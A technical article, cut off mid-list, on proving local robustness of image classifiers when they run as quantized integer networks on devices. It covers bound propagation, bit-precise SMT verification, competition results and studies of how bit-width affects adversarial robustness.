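# Verifying image classifiers that run in quantized form on devices

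## What it means to verify an image classifier, and what quantization changes

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the types of road sign. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are made of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned numbers (the weights), adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer. Testing a classifier means running it on some images and counting the mistakes. Verifying it means proving mathematically that it behaves as required on *every* input in a stated set, including those that nobody will ever try. A verifier is software that searches for such a proof.

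Most verifiers reason about the real-valued model, an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers and never rounds. Phones, cameras, vehicles and microcontrollers rarely run such a network. Their makers usually apply quantization first, which converts the network's weights and intermediate values from floating-point numbers to low-bit integers, commonly of 8 bits. The resulting quantized classifier computes with integers, rounds and clips, so it is a different function from the one in the proof. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, conclude that verifying the original network provides no formal guarantee about the quantized one. The property may well still hold after quantization, but someone has to check that it does.

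### Why images

A proof needs a requirement precise enough for a computer to check, and engineers can write one directly for some networks. ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft on a collision course, has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. Researchers have used the same ten written properties over those inputs as test problems for years. Nobody can write such a requirement for recognizing pedestrians, because no known formula over the 150,528 colour values of a typical input picture is true of exactly the pictures that show a pedestrian. A formula that did this could classify the pictures without a neural network.

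Verification usually starts from an image that a human has already labelled, which avoids the need to define a class such as "pedestrian" formally. If the image shows a pedestrian, it still does when each pixel is made slightly lighter or darker, so the classifier should give all these variants, called the image's neighbourhood, the same label. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, note that the set of "relevant" neighbourhoods has no formal characterization, so researchers instead use the neighbourhoods of images in a test set.

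This modest demand is worth checking because classifiers often fail it. An adversarial example is an image with a small added disturbance, often invisible to a person, that changes the classifier's answer. Such images are easy to find. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran a verifier on about 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset of small grey images. They tested a simple two-layer network. When every pixel could change by up to 3% of the brightness range, the verifier found a misclassified variant for 695 digits and proved that none exists for 294. At 5%, the counts were 881 and 96.

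The remaining reason is convenience, because anyone can download MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) or ImageNet (large photographs) and attempt the same problems. Since 2020 an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), has run the tools with common file formats on rented computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce an input that the organisers can run. Seven tools were ranked in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025),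 and thirteen in 2026. The tool α,β-CROWN came first both times.

### What exactly a verifier proves

Write N(x) for the list of scores that the classifier computes for an image x, one score per class. The class with the highest score is the answer. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and the neighbourhood of x consists of all images x′ with

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

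The classifier has local robustness at x with radius ε if

for every x′ in the neighbourhood, argmax N(x′) = argmax N(x),

where argmax picks out the class with the highest score. Some authors measure brightness from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 in one paper and of 8 in another are the same thing.

The set is too large for any computer to check picture by picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and if each may go up or down by a single level, the neighbourhood holds up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures. The verifier therefore computes output bounds, which are proved lower and upper limits on the network's scores over the whole neighbourhood. It ultimately needs a bound on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin stays above zero throughout the neighbourhood, the classifier is robust there.

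A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "robust" misses no true property. Achieving both is hard because deciding local robustness is NP-hard, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Complete verifiers take a long time to run on deep networks. Incomplete ones are faster but fail to prove some true properties, and they fail more often as the network gets deeper or ε gets larger, as Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen explain.

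A program that implements a sound method is itself sound only if it has no bugs. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers and 2,637 accepted ones from the tool NeuralSAT, compared with one incorrect or unsupported answer and 3,164 accepted ones from α,β-CROWN. SobolBox, another entrant, estimates the range of the outputs from sampled inputs, which can miss the extremes. Its author describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound".

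### What local robustness leaves out

A proof for one test image covers only a small neighbourhood around that image. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the distance from each MNIST test image to the nearest other test image. Even the closest pair differed by 0.33 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the radius of a typical neighbourhood is far smaller. Proofs for a whole test set therefore leave almost all of the space between the images uncovered, and a new digit captured by a camera will lie in that space. The share of test images with a proof is best read as a statistic for comparing networks.

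Rotations and camera movements fall outside too. Turning a picture by two degrees hardly alters it for a human, but it can change pixels along every edge by far more than ε. Verifiers can treat such changes as a separate property, but so far only when the changes are tiny. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP tests whether a classifier of indoor objects keeps its answer when the camera moves by, for instance, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases and refuted 6. A patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, changes only a few pixels but can change them by any amount.

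Local robustness compares the classifier's answers on nearby pictures with its answer on the original, not with the correct label, so a classifier that returned "cat" for everything would be locally robust everywhere. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and provably continues to classify correctly within a given radius. One CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 competition classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% at a radius of 2/255. A network with the same architecture, trained for a radius of 8/255, classifies 57.2% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Certified accuracy also depends on the dataset's labels, so a mislabelled image can count as certified if the network provably returns the same wrong label.

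Labels can also be ambiguous, which makes the definition too strict. Some digits look like both a 1 and a 7, and a verifier will report a change from one to the other as a violation. Afzal and colleagues asked panels of other classifiers which labels they found acceptable for each counterexample, and judged 6.9% of the counterexamples on MNIST and 1.95% on CIFAR-10 to be spurious. A panel of networks is a questionable substitute for a human expert, so they also checked one network per dataset by hand. They found 79 of 695 counterexamples spurious for MNIST and 35 of 615 for CIFAR-10. The large majority of the violations were genuine by both methods.

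### How verifiers for the real-valued model work

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. At the input, each pixel may differ from its original value by up to ε in either direction. A neuron in the next layer adds up weighted inputs. To find its lowest possible value, the verifier uses the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight. To find the highest, it does the opposite. The verifier repeats this for each layer until it reaches the output scores.

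Interval arithmetic is sound and fast, but its bounds are often far too wide because it doesn't account for neurons depending on the same pixels. If two neurons both copy the same pixel, which ranges from 99 to 109, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −10 to 10. This extra width accumulates over many layers until the bounds on the class scores overlap and can't prove which class scores highest.

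Better verifiers keep track of each neuron as a linear function of the inputs, with a lower and an upper bounding function. Weighted sums cause no trouble here. The trouble comes from the activation function, in most of these networks ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, set out the standard treatment for a neuron whose input lies between l and u:

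- If u ≤ 0, the output is 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output equals the input.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier encloses the bent curve in a slanted band, from λx to λx − λl, with slope λ = u/(u − l).

For example, with l = −2 and u = 6, the slope is 0.75 and the band runs from 0.75x to 0.75x + 1.5. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the band includes every value from 0 to 1.5. The method is sound because the band contains every possible output, but it also contains outputs that cannot occur.

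When the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier uses branch and bound to remove that slack. It picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is negative and one where it is positive. In each case, that neuron's ReLU is a straight line, so the band between its bounding lines disappears. The verifier computes new bounds for both cases, drops any case in which the margin is certainly positive, and splits the rest further. It stops when no cases remain or when it finds an actual counterexample. With k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, so the running time can grow exponentially. α,β-CROWN runs branch and bound on graphics processors. The α in its name refers to tuning the slopes of the bounding lines by gradient ascent, and the β refers to using the assumptions from the splits to tighten the bounds.

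The 2026 results show how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, tries an attack and then bound propagation with tuned slopes, without splitting. It proved none of the 200 cases on TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet), where α,β-CROWN proved 139. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because the proposers had removed the cases that plain bound propagation settles.

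The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on four vision benchmarks of the 2026 competition, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16 | Convolutional, for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | Residual | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual, two sizes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
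| ViT | Small vision transformers, for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The figure of 138 million parameters is impressive and a little misleading. The VGGNet-16 set has only 18 cases, and they range from a change to a single pixel to a change to all 150,528 values. Meanwhile, transformers almost two thousand times smaller left 77 of 200 cases open at a radius of just one brightness level. The number of weights evidently says less about the difficulty than the kind of layer and the number of unstable neurons do. (Another tool, ACT, claimed all 200 transformer cases. The proposers had filtered out nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so this benchmark can hardly expose an unsound verifier, and the claim deserves some caution until others reproduce it.)

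Verifiers have only recently become able to handle object detection. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 cases in the competition's YOLO benchmark, but the benchmark uses images of 52 by 52 pixels and a detector with a much smaller core than the original. Time also limits verification, even for networks trained with verification in mind. On six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 cases were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

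### How a device computes with integers

Classifying one picture can take more than a billion floating-point operations. Stored as floating-point numbers, which normally occupy 32 bits each, the weights of VGGNet-16 fill about 550 megabytes. As 8-bit integers, they would fill a quarter of that. Integer circuits are also smaller and use less energy than floating-point ones, and some microcontrollers have no floating-point unit at all. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, a car computer designed for 8-bit networks.

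Quantization replaces a real number v by an integer q:

q = clip(round(v/s) + z), and back again: v ≈ s·(q − z).

The scale s is the size of one integer step. The zero point z is the integer that represents the real number 0. It matters when the values are not spread evenly around 0. For example, storing values between −1 and 3 as integers from 0 to 255 requires s = 4/255 and z = 64. Clipping replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint.

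Inside a layer, the device can then do nearly everything with integers. Each real product of a weight and an input is approximately s_w·s_x·(q_w − z_w)·(q_x − z_x), and the two scales are the same for all products in the sum. So the device

1. multiplies the integers and adds up the products, in a wider register (often 32 bits) so that nothing overflows;
2. adds the bias, a learned constant, also stored as an integer;
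3. multiplies the total by a single factor, s_w·s_x/s_y, to express it in the steps of the output, where s_y is the output's scale;
4. rounds the result to an integer and adds the output's zero point;
5. clips to the allowed range, which can do the work of ReLU at the same time if the range starts at the integer for 0.

If the scales are powers of two, the multiplication in step 3 is a bit shift. With inputs of 104 and 100, integer weights of 5 and 3, a bias of 35, zero points of 0 and a shift by three bits (division by 8), the sum is 520 + 300 + 35 = 855, and 855/8 is 106.875. Henzinger and colleagues round by cutting off the fraction, which gives 106, while Debbas and colleagues round to the nearest integer, which gives 107. Both describe an ordinary quantized network, but the difference in rounding makes the two networks different functions.

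With the fraction cut off, every sum from 848 to 855 gives 106, and any sum of 2,040 or more gives 255. A rounded and clipped ReLU therefore has one flat piece for every integer it can output. This is a problem for the verifiers described above, which rely on ReLU having only two straight pieces.

Developers can convert a network to integers in two ways. In post-training quantization, they run a few sample images through a trained network to see how large the intermediate values get, choose the scales accordingly, and round. This is quick and needs little data. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding and clipping during training so that the weights can adjust to them. It requires a training run but usually preserves more accuracy, especially at very low bit-widths (the number of bits for each stored or computed value). Neither method is designed to preserve a margin over a neighbourhood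 unless developers add that to the training goal.

### A proof that does not survive rounding

Consider a classifier with two classes and two pixels, and let its margin be 0.30·x₁ − 0.26·x₂. The picture has x₁ = 104 and x₂ = 100, on the scale from 0 to 255, so the margin is 31.2 − 26.0 = 5.2 and the answer is correct. Let ε be 5. The margin is lowest when the first pixel is as dark and the second as bright as the radius allows:

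0.30·99 − 0.26·105 = 29.7 − 27.3 = 2.4.

This is above zero, so the real-valued model is robust. For a network this simple, bound propagation finds the exact minimum without splitting.

Now round the weights to eighths. In units of 1/8, the weights are 2.4 and 2.08, and both become 2. The quantized margin is 2/8·x₁ − 2/8·x₂, and its worst case is

0.25·99 − 0.25·105 = −1.5.

The quantized classifier is not robust. Of the 121 pictures with whole-number pixels in the neighbourhood, it now misclassifies 21 and produces a tie on 7. It still classifies the original picture correctly, with a margin of 1.0, so an accuracy test on that picture would not reveal the problem.

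The quantization error, which is the difference between the outputs of the original and quantized networks on the same input, is between 3.9 and 4.5 everywhere in this neighbourhood. If someone had proved that it stays below 2.4, the old proof would have carried over.

Eighths are very coarse, of course. With 8-bit weights and a well-chosen scale, the worst case in this example is 2.42, practically the original value. One should not conclude that real classifiers are safe, since they round thousands of weights and then round again after every layer. Nor do more bits always help. With sixteenths the weights become 5/16 and 4/16 and the worst case rises to 4.69, better than the original, whereas with sixty-fourths it falls to 1.5. (Robustness that rises and falls with the bit-width also occurs in trained classifiers.)

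### Four assumptions behind a certificate

A certificate here is a proved statement of local robustness that someone relies on for a deployed network. The deployed network is the computation that actually runs on the device, including its number format, order of operations and software. Applying the proof to the device requires the following assumptions.

1. The arithmetic verified is the arithmetic run. Quantization is the most obvious way to violate this, but floating-point networks are not exempt, and rounding differences between machines can matter too. VNN-COMP's organisers now check every counterexample in one fixed software environment, and they put results that meet the output condition only to within 0.0001 in a category of their own, because different implementations may disagree about them. For quantized classifiers the direct answer is bit-precise verification: verification of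 the exact integer computation, including rounding and clipping. It usually relies on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers or bit-vectors can be satisfied, or on integer linear programming (ILP), which is optimisation under linear constraints with variables that must be integers. Both are much slower than bound propagation.

2. The supplier of the model is honest. Many device makers use networks that someone else trained. Such a network may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a chosen pattern in the input, the trigger, sets off. Proofs around ordinary test images will not reveal it if the trigger changes some pixels by more than ε. And a supplier who expects the customer to quantize the model can plan for that step.

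3. The weights in memory are those verified. In the two-pixel example, the first weight is the integer 2, which an 8-bit memory cell holds as 00000010. Flip the leftmost bit, and in the usual encoding of signed numbers the weight becomes −126. The margin on the unchanged picture drops from 1 to −1,663.

4. The attacker makes only small pixel changes. The radius limits each pixel separately, and it binds the proof and not the attacker. In the real-valued model above, with its sound proof for ε = 5, it is enough to darken the first pixel by 18 levels and leave the second alone: 0.30·86 − 0.26·100 = −0.2.

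## A digit classifier verified at six to ten bits

Researchers first applied bit-precise verification to networks with one-bit values. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner published the first complete method for networks with many bits per value. They applied it to a small handwritten-digit classifier at five bit-widths and compared the results with those of a verifier for the real-valued model.

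### From the update rule to a formula

Their number format is simpler than one with separate scales and zero points. Each value occupies B bits, of which F hold the fraction, so the integer x̄ stands for the real number x̄/2ᶠ. To quantize a weight or a bias, they multiply it by 2ᶠ and round. Neuron i then computes

x̄ᵢ = clip( b̄ᵢ + shift( Σⱼ w̄ᵢⱼ·x̄ⱼ ) ),

where w̄ᵢⱼ are the integer weights and b̄ᵢ is the integer bias. The shift divides by 2ᶠ and drops the remainder. It is necessary because the product of two numbers with F fractional digits has 2F of them. The clip keeps the result between 0 and 2ᶠ·N, where N is a fixed cap (7 in the experiment).

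With F = 4, a neuron's weights of 0.30 and −0.26 and its bias of 0.2 become 5, −4 and 3 in sixteenths. If the inputs are 48 and 21 (3 and 1.3125), the weighted sum is 240 − 84 = 156. The shift divides this by 16 and rounds the result, 9.75, down to 9. Adding the bias gives 12, which represents 0.75. Exact arithmetic with the original weights and bias gives about 0.759.

All these operations exist in the logic of bit-vectors, whose variables are strings of bits of a fixed length and whose operations match those of a processor. Giacobbe and colleagues use three variables and three equations for each neuron:

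- x″ᵢ = Σⱼ w̄ᵢⱼ·xⱼ
- x′ᵢ = b̄ᵢ + ashr(x″ᵢ, F)
- xᵢ = 0 if x′ᵢ is negative, M if x′ᵢ ≥ M, and x′ᵢ otherwise, with M = 2ᶠ·N

The operator ashr is the arithmetic right shift, which preserves the sign of a number. The robustness test joins three conditions with "and": the input lies within ε of the test image, every neuron obeys its equations, and some wrong class scores higher than the right one. The SMT solver looks for values that meet all three. If it finds some, the pixel values among them are an adversarial example for the integer network. If it proves there are none, the network is robust at that image. Since the variables can take only finitely many values, the solver must eventually reach one of these two outcomes.

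The variables also have to be wide enough for the sums. A product of two B-bit numbers can need 2B bits, and adding k products can need another log₂ k. With 10-bit values and 64 products this makes 20 + 6 = 28 bits. (The first hidden layer adds up 784 products, but one factor in each is an 8-bit pixel, and 10 + 8 + 10 also makes 28.)

The rounding rule matters here too when sums are negative. Giacobbe and colleagues describe the division as rounding towards zero, so that −2.5 becomes −2, whereas an arithmetic shift rounds down and gives −3. In a preprint with the same title, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019) define the step as rounding down, which agrees with the formula.

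### Adding in a tree

A neuron in the second hidden layer of their classifier adds up 64 products. A processor normally adds them one at a time to a running total, and a formula that copies this contains a chain of 63 additions. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum into two halves, split each half again, and so on, which produces a balanced tree in which every product passes through only six additions. Both layouts give the same total because integer addition without overflow doesn't depend on the order. (Floating-point addition does, since it rounds at every step.)

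The solver Boolector was much faster with the tree than with the chain. At 6 bits, its median time per image was 18 minutes with the tree and 3 hours 25 minutes with the chain. At 7 bits or more, it exceeded the 16-hour limit every time with the chain, but with the tree it could handle the networks with 7 to 10 bits. Three other solvers, Z3, CVC4 and Yices2, ran out of time or memory at 6 bits with either layout.

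Giacobbe and colleagues observed this speed-up, and their only suggested explanation is that Boolector apparently doesn't rearrange long sums by itself. The depth of the chain is another plausible reason. Solvers of this type translate additions into logic gates, and in a chain the effects of fixing one bit may have to pass through dozens of adders before a contradiction appears.

### Why more bits can make a network less robust

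As the two-pixel example showed, more bits do not always help, because rounding errors do not shrink steadily. The number 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, to 1/4 with two, and to 3/8 with three (a tie, rounded up). The rounded value falls and then rises, although each extra bit halves the largest possible error.

Giacobbe and colleagues built a tiny network in which this changes the class. It has one input and two outputs. The lower output copies the input. The upper output doesn't depend on the input. It comes from a fixed series of calculations that starts from 1/2. All the weights are exact even with one fractional bit, so only the intermediate results lose precision.

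| Calculation | 1 fractional bit | 2 fractional bits | 3 fractional bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 × 3/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 − the previous result | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The previous result × 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| The previous result × 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

With three fractional bits nothing is lost, so the upper output has its true value of 3. The output is too low with two bits and too high with one. In the one-bit case, the first product loses 1/4, and subtracting the smaller value gives a larger result.

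Now suppose the input is 3/2, the upper class is correct, and changes of up to 1 are allowed. The lower output can then reach 5/2. This is less than the upper output with one fractional bit (4) or three (3), but more than the upper output with two (2), so only the two-bit network is vulnerable. If the input is instead 9/2, the lower class is correct, and changes of up to 2 are allowed, the lower output can fall to 5/2, and only the two-bit network is robust. The other two networks are vulnerable to different attacks, since the one-bit network misclassifies an input of 7/2 and the three-bit network does not.

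A proof at 10 bits therefore does not guarantee the same result for the same network at 8 bits, or vice versa. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports the same irregular pattern in networks trained on two small benchmarks, where the verdict on some properties flips repeatedly as the number of bits changes. The paper attributes this to properties that hold or fail by a very small amount, so that any minor change in the implementation can reverse the verdict. If this is right, irregular verdicts should be uncommon among images with a comfortable margin.

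### The results for 244 digits

The classifier in the experiment has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. The usual count of 890 neurons includes the 784 input pixels, so only 106 neurons do any computing. Giacobbe and colleagues trained the network on MNIST in floating point, where it classified 94.7% of the test images correctly, and then quantized it. Accuracy on the full test set was 28.4% at 5 bits, 77.4% at 6, 91.5% at 7 and 94.7% at 10, so they studied the range from 6 to 10 bits.

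They checked the first 300 test images, with a perturbation radius ε of 1 grey level (out of 255) for the first 200 and 2 for the rest. For the real-valued model they used Reluplex, a complete verifier for ReLU networks. At least one method ran out of time on 56 images, which left 244 with an answer at every bit-width. The table gives numbers of images, converted from the published percentages.

| Bits | Classified correctly | Robust | Robust only as a real-valued model | Robust only after quantization | Median time |
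|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 179 | 170 | 61 | 8 | 18 min |
| 7 | 224 | 211 | 16 | 4 | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 225 | 217 | 7 | 1 | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 230 | 223 | 1 | 1 | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 233 | 223 | 1 | 1 | 8 h 58 min |
| Real-valued model | 231 | 223 | – | – | near zero |

The dangerous errors are in the fourth column, where Reluplex proved the real-valued model robust but the quantized classifier had an adversarial example. They occurred on 25.0% of the images at 6 bits, 2.9% at 8 bits and 0.4% at 10 bits.

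The 25% figure needs some qualification because robustness in the 2019 preprint is a form of certified accuracy, so an image that the classifier gets wrong without any disturbance counts as vulnerable. At 6 bits, the classifier misclassified 65 of the 244 undisturbed images, and only 9 others were vulnerable. At least 52 of the 61 failed proofs therefore concern images that an ordinary accuracy test would have shown to be misclassified. The errors at 8 bits are fewer but perhaps more worrying, because accuracy was above 92%.

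Standard accuracy on these images passed 90% at 7 bits, but robust accuracy didn't pass 90% until 9 bits. The authors conclude that acceptable robustness takes more bits than an accuracy test suggests. That seems right, but the evidence for a two-bit difference is weak, because robust accuracy at 8 bits was 88.9%, only three images short of 90%.

Adversarial examples did not always transfer to the quantized networks either. Among the images vulnerable in both versions, 8% of the attacks found on the real-valued model failed on the 6-bit network and 20% failed on the 10-bit network. The more precise network resisted more of them, which looks odd. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that attacks have to be more exactly targeted at higher precision, but the percentages correspond to about one image out of 13 and four out of 20, so chance could explain much of the difference. The 7-bit and 9-bit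 networks classified one altered image of a 0 as a 5, while the 8-bit and floating-point networks still classified it as a 0.

They also tested how well a standard attack, the iterative fast gradient sign method (IFGSM), could replace the solver. IFGSM changes the pixels in small steps that follow the network's gradient. It missed adversarial examples for 3 images at 6 bits, 4 at 7 bits, 2 each at 8 and 9 bits, and none at 10. (The rows of the published table add up to more than 100%, seemingly because the last column counts all non-robust images, including the missed ones.) These misses are at most 1.6% of the 244 images at any bit width. But an attack is only needed when the classifier labels the original image correctly, and from 6 to 9 bits there were only 37 cases in which it did so but misclassified some neighbour. IFGSM apparently missed 11 of these, so it is a much less reliable substitute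 for a proof than the 1.6% suggests.

### The price of exactness, and what one small network can show

The median time rose thirtyfold from 6 to 10 bits. The checks took 8,009 processor hours in total, while Reluplex solved most real-valued instances almost instantly. Henzinger and colleagues later reduced the time by orders of magnitude with better encodings.

Giacobbe and colleagues also tried a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons. This time they simulated 6-bit rounding during training, and the quantized network was 98.47% accurate, compared with 98.56% in floating point. According to the preprint, the solver ran out of time on 2 of 198 correctly classified images at ε = 1 and on 34 of 195 at ε = 2. It found only five adversarial examples in all. At 7 bits, it could no longer handle the network. Reluplex also failed on this network, because of numerical instability, so there is no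 result for the real-valued network to compare with.

The table's results for each bit width don't apply to every network. Six bits severely harmed one digit classifier but barely harmed the convolutional network, which had a different architecture and was trained with rounding. The first network also used a crude format, with the same number of fractional bits in every layer after the input. A format that fits the scale to each layer would probably lose less.

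One network is enough to show that robustness can fail to carry over, since a single counterexample disproves a general rule. The evidence for how often this happens is weaker, because the percentages come from one trained network and only from the images that every method could finish, which may well be the easier ones. The radii are also only one or two grey levels, where robust accuracy is just 3 to 5 percentage points below standard accuracy. The results don't show how the gap between the real-valued and quantized verdicts would grow at a radius of 8.

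The encoding can also check properties other than robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts students' mathematics scores, and computed the largest possible difference between the predictions for two students who differ only in gender. This difference was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits, while the average test error hardly changed, so quantization can evidently worsen a property that test error doesn't measure.

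### Larger networks: studies that attack instead of prove

Research on bit-width in larger vision models mostly relies on attacks. A successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable, but an attack may fail only because it was weak. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and for quantized networks it can be far above the true value.

The reason is gradient masking. Rounding turns the network's output into a step function whose flat parts have a gradient of zero, so an attack that follows gradients gets no direction even if an adversarial example is close by. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, found severe masking and concluded that quantization offers no robust protection. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) reports that attacks with full access to a 2-bit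 network did less damage than attacks prepared on a different network. Full access should be an advantage, so the apparent robustness was false. With another activation function, this reversal disappeared and the quantized network was slightly less robust than the original.

Accuracy under attack can greatly overstate a quantized network's robustness. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested networks for microcontrollers on CIFAR-10. A search-based attack reduced accuracy to 6.1% for the floating-point network and 16.4% for the 16-bit version, but only to 82.3% for the 8-bit version. Adversarial pictures made for the floating-point network reduced the 8-bit version's accuracy to 29.9%. Most of the 8-bit version's apparent protection therefore came from the attack's difficulty in searching a function that changes in steps.

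Costa and Pinto still consider 8-bit networks more robust in general, because successful attacks had to change the images more. In one case on CIFAR-10, the change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 for the 8-bit network and 0.01 for the original. This could mean that the 8-bit network's nearest adversarial example is farther away, or that the attack missed a closer one, and only a complete verifier could determine which.

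More recent results are evidence against a real advantage. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) used an attack that doesn't depend on the quantized network's own gradients, with a radius of 8/255. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.3% to 38.0% for the 8-bit network and from 84.8% to 40.2% for the floating-point one. On a person-detection task, the 8-bit network did slightly better under attack, at 75.7% compared with 74.4%. Huckelberry and colleagues present this as evidence of weaknesses specific to quantized hardware, but their figures fit better with the simpler reading that 8-bit quantization made little difference to robustness. Both networks are much less robust than 40% suggests, given how much the search-based attack damaged the same type of floating-point network with smaller changes.

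The main contrary result comes from *RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which tested four architectures on ImageNet at 2 to 8 bits and found that networks with fewer bits resisted attacks better. For ResNet50, accuracy under the worst of several attacks was 3.0% in floating point, 3.5% to 6.2% at 8 bits and 7.2% to 13.7% at 4 bits, depending on the quantization method. Some of the attacks use no gradients, so gradient masking may not explain all of this. But the effect appeared only for the smallest disturbances, and at larger ones accuracy was close to zero for every network. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the smallest limit was half a brightness level. No other picture with whole-number pixel values is that close to a photograph, so a camera could never deliver such an attack.

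Why do the studies disagree so much? Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, attribute it to differences in training and in the strength of the attack. They quantized one architecture in many ways on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, fewer bits helped against very weak attacks, while at a radius of 8/255 accuracy was practically zero at every bit-width. If the original had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, quantization afterwards barely affected it: accuracy under attack was 46.4% in floating point and 47.8% at 4 bits. (Li and colleagues describe this as a decline with fewer bits, which their own numbers don't support.)

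Retraining affected robustness much more than rounding did. Further training the adversarially trained network on clean images with simulated quantization reduced its accuracy under attack to 0.13% or less at every bit-width where training succeeded. Accuracy under attack also fell to zero without quantization, so the loss came from training on clean images. A developer who fine-tunes a robust network to recover accuracy after quantization could lose its robustness in the same way, while a test on clean images would show an improvement.

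*ARQ* (2024) chooses a separate bit-width for each layer and certifies the resulting network by taking a vote over many noisy copies of an image, which gives a robust radius with high probability. At one of three noise levels on CIFAR-10, networks that needed as much computation as 4- or 5-bit ones had a larger average certified radius than the floating-point original, so a search for good bit-widths can offset the loss from rounding. The certificate applies to the vote, so it doesn't show that a single run of the quantized network is robust.

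The findings agree better on ordinary disturbances such as noise, blur and fog, under which models with more bits tend to be more accurate. Xiao and colleagues measured ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted images as 32.8% in floating point, 31.7% at 8 bits and between 23.3% and 26.4% at 2 bits. *Recti-Q* (2026) describes 4-bit models that nearly keep their accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures but lose substantially more than the originals under corruption.

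The number of bits alone is still a poor predictor of accuracy. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) compares four vision transformers with the same architecture. At 4 bits, their accuracy on ordinary images dropped by 11.9% to over 17%, depending on how each had been trained. The choice of quantization method can matter even more. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026), vision transformers at 4 bits classified 47.3% of corrupted ImageNet pictures correctly when quantized with AdaLog and 18.9% with PTQ4ViT. With AdaLog, accuracy was also slightly higher at 6 bits (54.8%) than at 8 (53.9%).

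## Exact verification of larger quantized classifiers

At 10 bits, Giacobbe and colleagues' bit-vector method took about nine hours for a typical handwritten digit. Exact methods for the same kind of task, proving the local robustness of small image classifiers, have since become much faster. Researchers simplified the formula, then replaced the SMT solver with an ILP solver, and later settled the easy images without calling a solver.

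### Shrinking the bit-vector formula

Henzinger and colleagues kept the bit-vector encoding and the solver Boolector, but simplified the formula first. To do so, they run interval bound propagation on the integer network. Plain intervals suit quantized networks better than one might expect. Clipping at both ends makes the tighter linear bounds less effective, while it also stops intervals from growing beyond the largest value a neuron can output. The resulting limits on each neuron allow two simplifications, and a third uses only the weights:

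- **Dead branches.** A clipped ReLU has three cases, because its input can lie below 0, above the maximum or in between. If the maximum is 63 and the input always lies between 5 and 50, the output equals the input and the solver has no cases to distinguish. If the input lies between −40 and −3, the output is always 0.
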